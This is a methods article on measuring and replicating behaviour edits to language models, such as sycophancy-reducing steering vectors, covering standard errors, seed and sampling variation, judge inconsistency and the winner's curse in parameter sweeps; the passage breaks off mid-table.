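# Reproducing results on edited language-model behaviour: recording sweeps and confirming the best setting on fresh data

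## What a behaviour edit is and what a claimed optimum says

A behaviour edit is a change to a language model that aims to alter one behaviour, such as how often the model refuses requests. Another common target is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's opinion regardless of its merit. Researchers make these edits to correct a fault without training a new model and to learn how models work inside. Most edits have adjustable settings, so a team tries many versions, scores each on a set of test questions, and publishes the best one, called the claimed optimum, with the gain it brought. Anyone who wants to use it needs to know how much of that gain will recur.

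### Three kinds of edit

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it uses its weights, which are numbers set during training, to compute activations, which are long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways of adapting a trained model by what they change: fine-tuning changes the weights, prompting changes the input, and steering changes the activations. Behaviour edits can be sorted the same way. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at some layer while the model runs. A weight edit changes the stored weights, so the model computes different activations from then on. Rewritten instructions change only the text that the model reads before the user's question, usually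 the system prompt.

Weight edits vary most in form. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) describes an edit that subtracts the original weights θ from those of a fine-tuned copy to get τ, then sets the new weights to θ + λτ. Setting λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and a negative λ moves the weights the opposite way. *WAQS* (2026) lists other weight edits that need no further training, including directional ablation, which removes one direction from every weight matrix that writes to the model's running state. In *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, Noël compresses one direction in a single weight matrix and reports that the rate of sycophantic choices falls steadily as the compression increases. He found such a matrix in ten of the eleven open models he examined.

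Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, tested instructions and steering on the same 50 questions. A system prompt telling Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat to do the opposite of sycophancy lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60. Subtracting a steering vector, without that prompt, lowered it to 0.56. Adding the vector also lowered it, to 0.60, although it was expected to raise it.

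### How contrastive activation addition works

The steering method in that experiment, contrastive activation addition, starts from pairs of texts that differ only in the behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues took two-option multiple-choice questions and wrote each one out twice, once followed by the letter of the sycophantic answer and once by the letter of the other. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) includes one such question, in which a researcher introduces herself and complains that private firms have too much influence on her field. The two versions are identical up to the last letter, so subtracting the activations of one from those of the other largely cancels whatever they encode about the question's topic or wording.

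The next step is to run the model on every text and record the activations at one layer, at the position of the answer letter. For each pair the researchers subtract the activations of the non-sycophantic version from those of the sycophantic version, and then average the differences over all N pairs:

v = (1/N) × Σ (a⁺ᵢ − a⁻ᵢ)

Here a⁺ᵢ stands for the activations on the sycophantic version of pair i, and a⁻ᵢ for those on the other version. An earlier method used a single pair of prompts; averaging over hundreds of pairs reduces the noise in the vector. To apply it, the researchers intervene while the model is producing an answer and replace the activations h at the chosen layer with

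h' = h + strength × v

A positive strength pushes the model towards sycophancy and a negative one pushes it away.

Real activations have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. Suppose the first pair gives (3, 1) for the sycophantic version and (1, 2) for the other, a difference of (2, −1). The second pair gives (6, 3) and (2, 2), a difference of (4, 1). The average difference is v = (3, 0). At a strength of −0.5, the edit adds −0.5v, which changes activations of (5, 2) to (3.5, 2). The later layers then process the altered activations as they would any others.

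### Where the choices enter

The formula leaves many choices open. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) also used contrastive activation addition to make a sycophancy vector, for Google's Gemma 2 27B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B. Their version and the one Hundia and colleagues used both differ from the original at almost every step.

| Choice | Panickssery and colleagues | Kelkar and colleagues | Hundia and colleagues, multiple choice |
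|---|---|---|---|
| Where they read activations | Answer letter | Final token of the prompt | Answer letter |
| Layer | Sweep over all layers | Fixed in the middle of the stack | Sweep over 22 layers |
| Size of the vector | Same length for every behaviour | Length 1 | Raw average difference |
| Strengths | −1 and 1 for the layer sweep, then a wider range | ±500 to ±5,000 on Gemma, ±50 to ±500 on Qwen | 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 |
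| Where they add the vector | Every token after the prompt | Every token | The bracket before the answer letter |
| Questions for choosing the setting | The 50 test questions | A tuning half of 300 questions | 50 validation questions |

A strength of 2,000 in one study and a strength of 2 in another may have equally strong effects, because the effect depends on the length of the vector and the size of the activations it is added to. Kelkar and colleagues used strengths ten times smaller on Qwen for this reason. A paper that reports the strength but not how the vector was scaled does not specify the setting.

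The contrast data and the prompt template also affect the steering vector, though not always the score. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) built vectors from seven types of prompt and compared them on 36 sets of questions about model behaviour. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in different directions but performed about equally well. The position at which researchers read the activations can affect the score far more. When Hundia and colleagues moved from multiple choice to free text, they built vectors in three ways and scored the results from 0 to 1. For hallucination in Llama 3.1 8B, the best layer reached 0.98 with activations averaged over the whole response, 0.97 with the last token before the response, and 0.39 with the last token of the response. The unsteered model scored between 0.25 and 0.28.

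The scoring method also matters. In multiple choice, a researcher can count answers or average the probabilities of the answer letters. Free text needs a judge, usually another language model, which can score damaged output as a success. Hundia and colleagues found that strong steering often produces gibberish, which a judge may rate as hallucination. They therefore added a second score for fluency and discarded every setting where more than a few of the 32 responses failed it. A different cutoff could in principle have changed which setting won, although they report that for most settings, either nearly all the responses were fluent or most were not.

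A setting is one combination of such choices, and a sweep is a set of runs that tries many settings. The number of settings is the product of the number of options for each choice. Hundia and colleagues tried 22 layers at 5 strengths, which makes 110 steered runs for one behaviour in one model. Their three ways of building a vector from free text raise that to 330. Searching in stages takes fewer runs. Panickssery and colleagues found the best layer at a constant strength, then varied the strength. With 8 layers and 5 strengths, this takes 12 runs instead of 40, but as they acknowledged, it misses any layer that works best at another strength. Researchers can also fix a choice beforehand. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the layer just past the middle for every model and reports no numbers from a layer search for each model. Researchers also run sweeps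 for weight edits, such as over λ in task arithmetic, and for instructions, such as over wordings of a system prompt.

### Repeat, replicate, generalise

When a team says its result is reproducible, it may mean that the result repeats (the same code gives the same number), replicates (a new sample gives a similar number) or generalises (the effect holds in other conditions). These claims need different evidence.

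A result repeats if running the same code with the same model, questions and seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices) gives the same score. This tests the record and the software, but it doesn't show that the score is correct, because an error in the scoring code would recur in every run.

A result replicates if the same procedure gives a similar score on a new sample, meaning new questions of the same kind or new random choices. Measured gains vary from run to run, so the team has to say beforehand what would count as similar.

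A result generalises if the effect holds under different conditions, for example in another model, or in free conversation when it was first measured on a multiple-choice test. An effect can replicate many times and still fail to generalise.

*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) reproduced a large gain with a different edit. In an earlier study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had edited the weights of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and raised its score on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 from 7.9% to 48.1%. Kundu gave the same task to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which raised the score from 6.7% to between 51.4% and 58.1%, depending on how many trial runs of the small model it could use. GPT-6 Astra had removed a direction inside the network that made the model loop, whereas Claude changed the output end. Kundu therefore replicated the recipe, the whole procedure that produces an edit, though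 with a different editor. Neither study could make the recipe work on a second small model, Gemma 3 270M, where Kundu measured a change of −0.8 points. Gemma rarely loops, so such an edit had little to repair.

The established terms don't help distinguish these claims. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" for consistent results from the same data and code, and "replicability" for consistent results across studies that each collect their own data. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) surveys existing definitions and includes one that is nearly the opposite: "Reproducibility requires changes; replicability avoids them." The Association for Computing Machinery, which awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, swapped the meanings of its two terms in 2020 (ACM, *New Changes to Badging Terminology*),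 so the same word can mean different things on badges from before and after the change. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) comes closest to the division above by distinguishing technical, statistical and conceptual replicability.

### An invented example

Suppose a team wants to make a model less sycophantic. It makes a steering vector at each of 8 layers and tries each vector at 5 strengths, which gives 40 settings. It tests every setting on the same 200 questions and marks each of the 8,000 steered answers as sycophantic or not. The 200 questions are the selection set, because the team uses the scores on them to choose the best setting.

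The unedited model gives 120 sycophantic answers, or 60%. The best of the 40 settings gives 104, or 52%. The team reports that steering at this layer and strength reduces sycophancy by 8 percentage points.

| | Sycophantic with the edit | Not sycophantic with the edit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic without the edit | 92 | 28 | 120 |
| Not sycophantic without the edit | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Total | 104 | 96 | 200 |

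The net gain of 16 answers is the difference between 28 that improve and 12 that worsen. Such mixed results are normal for steering. Braun notes that a vector that helps on average often does nothing for some questions and has the opposite effect on others. The size of the gain is also realistic. Kelkar and colleagues' purpose-made vector lowered the sycophancy rate of Gemma 2 27B by 8.9 points from 59.7%. Unlike the invented team, they chose the steering strength on separate questions, reasoning that choosing it on the test data would inflate the results.

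The 8-point claim is correct as a description of one run on 200 questions, and anyone with the code and the seed should be able to repeat it. Most readers will take it as a prediction that the same setting removes about 8 points on new questions. Supporting that prediction requires replicating the result, but the team has only one run of the winning setting, which it picked because it did well on these same 200 questions. The sweep did not test whether steering makes the model less sycophantic in ordinary conversation, or whether the same layer works in another model.

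To call a setting the optimum is also to claim that it is better than the other 39. If the runner-up left 106 sycophantic answers, the only evidence for preferring one layer and strength to another would be a difference of two answers out of 200.

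## How much a measured gain varies from run to run

If the invented team repeated the experiment with its winning layer and strength, it would probably not measure a gain of 8 points again. To judge the gain, readers need to know how much the result varies when the setting stays the same. Researchers usually report this variation as a standard deviation, the typical distance of one result from the average, or as a standard error, the standard deviation an estimate would have over many repetitions of the experiment.

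At least six things can change the result at a fixed setting. A team can measure the effect of each by varying it and keeping the others constant.

| Source of variation | How to measure it | Visible in the scatter of one run? |
|---|---|---|
| Which questions are in the test | Compute a standard error from the per-question results, or draw new questions | Yes |
| Which examples built the vector | Rebuild the vector from new examples and score every version on the same questions | No |
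| Training seed of a weight edit | Retrain with several seeds and score every model on the same questions | No |
| Sampled text | Generate the answers again with new sampling seeds | Yes |
| Numerical differences | Repeat the run with other batch sizes or hardware | Mostly |
| Inconsistency of an AI judge | Have the judge score the same saved answers again | Yes, unless the judge leans one way |

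Noise that affects each question separately adds to the scatter of the per-question results, so a team can estimate it from a single run. Its effect on the measured gain shrinks as the test includes more questions. Using a different vector or a different set of trained weights can shift many answers together. A single run uses only one vector or set of weights, so its results can't show how another would have done.

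### The error from sampling questions

For each question, let x be +1 if the edit removes a sycophantic answer, −1 if it introduces one, and 0 if the verdict stays the same. The average of x over n questions is the net gain, d. Squaring x turns every change into 1, so the average of x² is q, the share of answers that change in either direction. A variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, which here is q − d². Averaging over n independent questions divides the variance by n, and the square root gives the paired standard error:

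standard error of d = √((q − d²) / n)

In the team's run, 28 of the 200 answers improved and 12 worsened, so q = 40/200 = 0.20 and d = 16/200 = 0.08. The standard error is √((0.20 − 0.0064)/200) = 0.031, or 3.1 points. The gain looks about 2.6 standard errors from zero, with a 95% interval from roughly 2 to 14 points. This result is too favourable, because the formula does not account for the team picking the best of 40 settings.

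A team that kept only the two percentages, 60% and 52%, would have to treat them as coming from unrelated sets of questions:

√(0.60 × 0.40/200 + 0.52 × 0.48/200) = 0.049

Treating the two runs as unrelated puts the same gain only 1.6 standard errors from zero. This calculation ignores the pairing of answers by question. A question that draws a sycophantic answer from the unedited model tends to draw one from the edited model too, and 160 of the 200 verdicts are the same in both runs. Subtracting question by question removes the variation the two runs share. To reach a standard error of 3.1 points with unrelated sets, the team would need about 506 questions in each.

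The formula can also be used to compare two settings. Suppose the winner and the runner-up, which were two answers apart, disagreed on 20 questions, 11 in the winner's favour and 9 against. Then q = 0.10 and d = 0.01, so the difference is 1 point, with a standard error of 2.2 points.

For a measure that isn't yes or no, such as the probability of an answer, the variance of the per-question differences replaces q − d². That variance can be large for steering. The workshop paper *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) shows this for the seven types of prompt it compared. The researchers built each vector from 250 examples, tested it on 500 questions and measured how far steering moved the model's preference between the two answers. All seven types had a positive average effect and high variance across questions. Steering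 moved the preference the wrong way on about a third of the questions, and the share for a single behaviour ranged from 3% to 50%. Many of those shifts would be too small to change the answer. Still, when effects vary this much between questions, the average over a small test depends heavily on which questions it includes.

Benchmarks that generate their own questions allow a direct check of how much scores vary between draws. *DERELAB* (2026), which tests reasoning with rules that have exceptions, reports scores for eight models on 20 separate draws of its questions, with an intraclass correlation of 0.949. About 95% of the variance in scores therefore came from lasting differences between models and tasks, and about 5% from the draw. Variation within most models was low. This is good evidence that the benchmark ranks dissimilar models consistently, but weaker evidence about small gains,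 because the correlation depends on how far apart the models are. If their true scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, a correlation of 0.949 would correspond to a standard deviation of 4.6 points between draws, enough to hide many behavioural gains.

### When questions are related

The paired formula assumes that the questions are independent. Test sets often break this assumption, because their makers write several questions from one template, ask several about the same passage, or add paraphrases to make the set larger. If the edit changes the answer to one of these related questions, it will probably change the answers to the others.

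In *The Confidence Manifold*, a study of how language models internally represent correct and incorrect answers, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote five paraphrases of each answer across 817 questions. Paraphrases of the same answer clustered together, with an F ratio (variation between answers relative to variation among paraphrases) of 17.4. With five paraphrases per answer, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77 between two paraphrases of the same answer. They also kept all versions of a question on the same side of the training/test split.

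To allow for related questions, a team adds up the deviations x − d within each family of questions before squaring them:

clustered standard error = (1/n) × √(Σ over families of (sum of x − d within the family)²)

If every family has one member, this reduces to the paired formula. For families of equal size m, in which the x values of any two members have correlation ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of about √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Suppose the team's 200 questions were 50 families of four, with ρ = 0.5. The factor is √2.5, or 1.58, so the standard error rises from 3.1 to 4.9 points, and the gain is then only 1.6 standard errors.

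A team should cluster its standard errors whenever it drew or wrote its questions in groups. Repeated answers to one question also form a group, so ten sampled answers to each of 200 questions are not 2,000 independent observations. Questions that merely share a topic don't need clustering if the team drew each one independently from the population of questions it wants to describe.

### Rebuilding the vector

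Contrastive activation addition has no random step once the examples are fixed. Running it with three seeds gives the same vector each time, apart from rounding, unless the seed also determines which examples are used. To measure how much the vector varies by chance, a team has to change the examples.

Braun did this for the 36 behaviours in the prompt comparison, using layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat. For each behaviour, Braun built a reference vector from 500 pairs, then built vectors from random subsets of 15, 30 and so on up to 150 pairs, with 25 trials at each size. Braun compared these vectors with the reference using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For most behaviours, the average similarity passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. Braun concluded that about 150 pairs are enough for a stable vector in most cases, and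 used 250 by default. Behaviours that respond well to steering tended to need fewer pairs, so the least stable vectors belong to the behaviours where the gain is also least reliable.

The figure of 150 is probably optimistic, because every subset came from the same 500 pairs as the reference. If each pair's difference is a common direction plus independent noise, a similarity of 0.95 between the vectors built from 150 pairs and from all 500 corresponds to only about 0.86 between vectors built from two separate sets of 150. The workshop paper has a similar problem with overlap. Braun and colleagues report that vectors built from 5 to 30 examples vary widely, whereas vectors built from 200 to 500 have similarities above 0.99. Each of their datasets contains 1,000 examples, so two random draws of 500 would share at least 250 on average.

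A vector's direction is also a poor guide to its effect. In the workshop paper, vectors built from different types of prompt performed about equally well, although their similarities were only 0.07 to 0.86. A rebuilt vector might therefore point in a different direction and give the same gain, or differ slightly and change answers that were close to a tie. Braun's subset test measured only direction, so it can't show how much the gain would vary. A team can measure this by building, say, five vectors from separate sets of examples, applying each at the same layer and strength to the same test questions, and taking the standard deviation of the five gains.

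### Retraining with another seed

Fine-tuning has random steps, such as the order of the training examples. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measures their effect in a 35-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to reason in Greek. The model's developers trained one configuration three times and varied only the seed.

| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
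|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The average score has a standard deviation of 4.4 points and a range of 7.7, more than the effect of any change to the data or the recipe that the developers tested. If they had trained an old recipe with seed 43 and a new one with seed 44, they could have reported a gain of nearly 8 points from a change that had no effect. Some of the apparent difference in ability may be a difference in format, because the run with seed 43 often left out the line that the scoring program reads (last column).

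Three runs give only a very rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the scores follow a normal distribution, these runs are compatible with a true value anywhere from about 2 to 28 points. The model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Its developers leave open whether this makes it more sensitive to the seed than an ordinary model.

If the invented team's edit were a fine-tune with this much seed variation, the team would have to combine the two errors, giving √(3.1² + 4.4²) = 5.4 points. Its gain of 8 would be 1.5 standard errors from zero. Weight edits made without training, such as directional ablation, have no training seed. If the direction is derived from examples, a team can vary those examples to test the edit, as it would for a steering vector.

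### Sampled text

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and in ordinary use the software picks one at random. The temperature controls how random the choice is. At any temperature above zero, the same model can answer the same question differently each time.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models with 20 sampling seeds each on three mathematics benchmarks. They reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points between seeds, with the largest on AIME'24 (30 problems) and AMC'23 (40 problems). On tests this small, one more correct answer adds 2.5 to 3.3 points. The upper end of their range is hard to explain by sampling alone, since 30 independent answers can't produce a true standard deviation above 9.1 points. In their later evaluation with ten seeds, the standard deviations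 on AIME'24 were 3.3 to 7.7 points for DeepSeek's R1-Distill 1.5B and the models trained from it.

Noise of that size can produce a published gain. The developers of OpenRS, a group of models trained from R1-Distill 1.5B, reported improvements of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten runs on AIME'24 and found no statistically significant difference between the three OpenRS models, which scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, and R1-Distill 1.5B, which scored 28.7%. They recommend at least ten runs for small benchmarks. Behaviour tests usually have more questions and shorter answers than AIME'24, so their sampling noise should be smaller, and a test scored from the probabilities of the answer letters has no sampling noise.

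Sampling each question K times reduces this noise but cannot eliminate it. The variance q − d² is the sum of A, from real differences between questions, and B, from random sampling. Averaging K answers per question divides only B by K, so the standard error is √((A + B/K)/n). If A and B were equal in the team's run, ten answers per question would lower the standard error from 3.1 to 2.3 points, but getting it below 2.2 would require new questions.

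### Numerical differences

Repeated runs often differ even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most probable token. This happens because computers round numbers after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order varies with the graphics hardware and with the batch size, which is the number of requests processed at once. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one is picked, and the text can then differ from that token on.

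In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the effect with four models at temperature zero. They ran each model under 12 configurations, which combined two types of processor, two numbers of processors and three batch sizes. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.15 points on AIME'24 and 1.04 points on the 500 problems of MATH-500. Two models that don't write out long reasoning had standard deviations of 0.8 to 1.9 points across three benchmarks. With 32-bit numbers, no model's standard deviation exceeded 0.4 points on any of the three. Accuracy varies most when answers are long, because one early change can alter everything after it.

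Users of a commercial service can't control the batch size. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives this as the main explanation for varying results, since the batch size changes with the number of requests on the server (quoted in Willison, 2025). The company also published code that makes results independent of the batch size, and demonstrated it on Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. Researchers who steer a model normally run it themselves, so they can keep the batch size and hardware the same with and without the edit. A team testing a rewritten system prompt through a company's service can't do this, and should run both versions several times, alternating between them.

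Software can also cause larger differences that don't come from rounding. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran each model in two evaluation programs with the same hardware, sampling parameters and seeds. One model scored 26.6% on AIME'24 in both programs, while another scored 22.2% in one and 17.7% in the other. The programs may differ in how they format the question or extract the answer, and such a difference can affect every question in the same direction.

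The spread between repeated runs at temperature zero measures only numerical noise, though it is easily mistaken for sampling noise. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) labels its three runs with three seeds but explains that the seed has no effect on the model's output at this temperature. Reporting "three seeds" is therefore incomplete without saying what the seed controlled.

### An inconsistent judge

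An AI judge marking free text may give the same answer different verdicts on different occasions. A team can measure this inconsistency separately from the model's by saving the answers and having the judge mark them again.

Random judging errors make a gain look smaller and less certain. Suppose the judge reverses 5% of its verdicts at random, both on answers produced with the edit and on those produced without it. The invented team's gain would shrink on average from 8 points to 7.2, because the errors would hide some real changes. The share of answers that appear to change would rise from 20% to about 26%, because some unchanged answers would look different. The standard error would be 3.5 points, so the gain would drop from 2.6 to 2.0 standard errors.

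Marking the answers twice doesn't reveal a judge's consistent bias, such as treating polite disagreement as agreement. If the edit makes the model more polite, a judge with this bias will mismark more answers with the edit than without it, however many questions the team asks. A second judge, or a sample marked by people, can reveal the problem. Cho and colleagues note that the choice of judge can substantially change how well a method appears to detect errors, and they leave extending their work to free text as an open problem.

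### Whether many questions can replace many seeds

Repeating the whole procedure takes a lot of compute, so researchers may be tempted to build one vector and test it on many questions. Cho and colleagues reported doing this. They used three seeds to test how well they could detect correct answers from a model's activations, but for steering they fixed the seed at 42 and relied on 617 held-out questions for statistical power.

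The steering vector came from a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. On Alibaba's Qwen2 7B, the error rate was 56% without steering, 61% at a strength of −5 and 52% at +5, a difference of 9.1 points between the two strengths. Steering in a random direction changed the rate by 0.8 points, and steering at right angles to the probe's direction changed it by 0.3.

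The argument is sound in that an unlucky set of questions is unlikely to explain the swing. Even the formula for separate percentages, which ignores the pairing between results, gives a standard error of 2.8 points, so the swing is more than three standard errors from zero. The improvement over the unsteered model, from 56% to 52%, is less certain. It is about 1.4 standard errors from zero by the same formula, though a paired calculation would probably strengthen the evidence.

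All 617 steered answers, however, depend on the same vector. If rebuilding it would change the gain with a standard deviation of s, the variance of the measured gain is

s² + (q − d²)/n

Using more questions shrinks the second term but not the first. Building R vectors divides s² by R. The table uses q and d from the invented example and assumes that s is 3 points and that the question error is the same for every vector.

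| Vectors built | Test questions | Steered answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 4.3 points |
| 1 | 617 | 617 | 3.5 points |
| 1 | 3,085 | 3,085 | 3.1 points |
| 5 | 617 | 3,085 | 2.2 points |

With one vector, the standard error can't fall below 3 points, however many questions are tested. Testing five vectors on 617 questions each produces as many steered answers as testing one vector on 3,085, but gives a much smaller standard error. The extra vectors wouldn't reduce the error if s were close to zero, but a team with only one vector can't tell whether s is that small.

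How much this variation matters depends on what the team claims. If it publishes the vector as a file, users will apply exactly that vector, so a large test of it is enough to estimate its average effect on similar questions. But users of a published recipe will build their own vectors, and a single vector is only one sample of what the recipe can produce.

*The Confidence Manifold* contains some indirect evidence about the recipe. Across three seeds, the probes' accuracy at detecting correct answers hardly changed for ten of eleven models. Steering worked in the expected direction on all six models tested, with swings from 2.8 to 10.0 points. But probes can detect correct answers equally well using directions that steer differently, and the spread across six models mixes the effect of rebuilding with differences between the models.

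A larger test set can make the vector less stable when both draw on the same pool of questions. The benchmark in that study has 817, so holding out 617 for testing leaves at most 200 for building the vector.

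## Why the best setting in a sweep looks better than it is

The standard error of 3.1 points applies when a team picks its setting before seeing any results. The invented team instead measured 40 settings and reported the one with the largest gain. On average, a gain chosen this way is larger than the setting's true gain, even if the team makes no mistakes.

### Why the maximum favours luck

The measured gain of setting j is its true gain plus noise:

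mⱼ = tⱼ + eⱼ

The true gain tⱼ is the gain the team would measure with unlimited questions. For any setting the team chooses in advance, the noise eⱼ averages zero over many repetitions. But in a sweep the team picks the setting that scores highest, and a setting is more likely to score highest when its noise is positive.

Suppose two settings have no effect, and each is independently equally likely to measure +3 or −3 points. The better result is −3 only when both settings measure −3, which happens one time in four. A team that reports the better result will therefore report an average gain of 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 3 = 1.5 points, although the true gain is zero.

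The same holds for any number of settings. Let b be the setting with the highest true gain, t_b. The winner's measured gain is at least as high as b's, which averages t_b, so the winner's measured gain averages at least t_b. Its true gain is at most t_b. The winner's measured gain therefore exceeds its true gain on average, unless b wins every time.

This is the winner's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, described it in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the highest. They showed that the expected disappointment, the amount by which the chosen option falls short of its estimate, can be substantial. Their correction (2007) replaced the numbers in one figure but kept the pattern. Disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, because an option that is far better than the others doesn't need a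 lucky estimate to be picked.

A sweep of one setting can have the same bias. If a team tries one useless setting and reports it only when the gain is positive, the gains it reports will average 0.8 standard errors, or 2.5 points in this example.

### What 40 useless settings would show

If none of the K settings has any effect and each measured gain has a standard error of e, the largest measured gain averages κ × e, where κ is the expected maximum of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The table uses the team's standard errors of 3.1 points for 200 questions and 6.2 points for 50.

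| Settings tried | κ | Expected best gain, 200 questions | Expected best gain, 50 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.6 points | 7.2 points |
| 15 | 1.74 | 5.4 points | 10.8 points |
| 40 | 2.16 | 6.7 points | 13.4 points |
| 110 | 2.54 | 7.9 points | 15.8 points |
| 330 | 2.91 | 9.0 points | 18.0 points |

A sweep of 40 useless settings would therefore show a best gain of about 6.7 points. The team's 8-point gain looked convincing at 2.6 standard errors from zero, but each useless setting has a 0.5% chance of measuring at least that much, so the chance that at least one of the 40 does is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰ = 18%. In 64% of such sweeps, the winner's ordinary 95% interval would lie entirely above zero. The best gain would have to exceed 9.4 points for fewer than 5% of such sweeps to match it.

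### Settings that resemble one another

These figures assume that the noise in each setting is independent. In a real sweep the settings share some of it. All 40 gains come from the same 200 questions and subtract the same unedited answers, and neighbouring layers or strengths tend to change the same answers. Shared noise moves every gain up or down together, so it can't help one setting beat another. If the errors of any two settings have correlation ρ, the best of K useless settings averages

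κ × e × √(1 − ρ)

A team can estimate ρ from its per-question results. The winner and the runner-up disagreed on 20 of the 200 questions, so the difference between them has a variance of about 0.10 per question. With independent errors it would be about 0.39, twice the variance of a single setting's gain. The correlation is therefore 1 − 0.10/0.39 = 0.74. If every pair of settings were this correlated, 40 useless settings would show an expected best gain of 3.4 points. But the top two settings may well be neighbours, and settings at distant layers are probably less correlated. At ρ = 0.5 the expected best gain is 4.7 points, and the chance of reaching 8 points falls from 18% to about 9%.

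### Shrinking the estimate

Some settings probably do work, so the team needs an estimate of the winner's true gain that allows for both skill and luck. Smith and Winkler recommended Bayesian adjustment, which combines a measurement with an assumption about how much the true values vary. Suppose the true gains of the settings follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s. With independent noise, the best estimate of a setting's true gain is its measured gain multiplied by

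h = s² / (s² + e²)

If s is 2 points, h = 4/(4 + 9.61) = 0.294, and the winner's expected true gain is 0.294 × 8 ≈ 2.4 points. The uncertainty in this estimate has a standard deviation of 1.7 points, which gives a 95% range from −0.9 to 5.6. If the true gains average μ instead of zero, the estimate is μ + h × (m − μ).

This estimate needs no further correction for the number of settings. Trying more settings tends to produce a larger winning measurement, but under these assumptions a measurement of 8 points has the same meaning whether it came from a sweep of 4 or 400. In fact 8 points is just what this sweep should produce. The measured gains have a standard deviation of √(4 + 9.61) = 3.7 points, and the best of 40 averages 2.16 × 3.7 = 8.0. The average overstatement is

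κ × e² / √(s² + e²) = 5.6 points

Noise also makes the sweep worse at finding good settings. The largest of the 40 true gains averages 2.16 × 2 = 4.3 points, but the setting with the highest measured gain has an average true gain of only 2.4 points.

The estimate depends heavily on s. The winner's expected gain is 0.8 points if s = 1 and 5.0 points if s = 4. A team can estimate s² from the sweep by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the measured gains. If the 40 gains had a standard deviation of 3.7 points, this would give 13.6 − 9.6 = 4, so s = 2. When the settings share noise, the team should subtract only the variance of the unshared part. The formula then shrinks each setting's gain toward the sweep's average instead of toward zero.

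### A test with 600 held-out questions

Researchers have to score winners on fresh data to see whether real overstatements are this large. Hu and Tang (2026) did this in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* for edits to a model's instructions, not for activation steering or weight changes.

They set up a loop in which a model repeatedly rewrote its own instruction. In each round, the model received the current instruction, a description of the task and four questions it had answered wrongly, and wrote four new versions of the instruction. The loop scored these on a selection set and adopted the best one if it beat the current instruction, a rule called greedy acceptance. Each round was a sweep of four settings, and the loop ran for up to 20 rounds on the same selection set. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into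 77 types) and GSM8K (school mathematics). For each task, the researchers set aside 600 questions that were not used for selection.

Their selection model is the one above, except that it splits the noise into a part shared by all four candidates and a part specific to each. In their data the shared part was about 40% to 56% of the noise variance, so a ρ of 0.5 is realistic for rewrites of one instruction. Before the loop decides whether to accept the best candidate, that candidate's score is overstated by (1 − h) × √(s² + e²) × κ, where e now includes only the unshared noise. This is the formula from the previous section in another form.

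In a set of exploratory runs, Hu and Tang scored every candidate on the 600 questions. They then repeatedly split the questions in two, chose each round's best candidate on one part and measured it on the other. When they chose on 16 questions, the winner kept between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage over the average candidate. Across nine combinations of language model, task and software, with 8 to 256 selection questions, the statistical model's prediction of this share was off by 0.064 on average. The error fell to 0.034 when they replaced the normal distribution with the actual distribution of true gains.

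The normal version was too optimistic when a few rewrites were disastrous. A disastrous candidate increases s, which raises h, but we learn nothing from it about how the good candidates differ. The same problem could occur in a steering sweep that includes strengths high enough to produce gibberish.

### The pre-registered study

Hu and Tang next tested hypotheses they had written down in advance. The study covered four combinations of model and task, with eight seeds each and a new set of 600 held-out questions per task. The examples of wrong answers now came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. The gap in the table is the final instruction's score on the selection set minus its accuracy on the held-out questions.

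| Model and task | Held-out gain, 16 selection questions | Gap | Held-out gain, 256 selection questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
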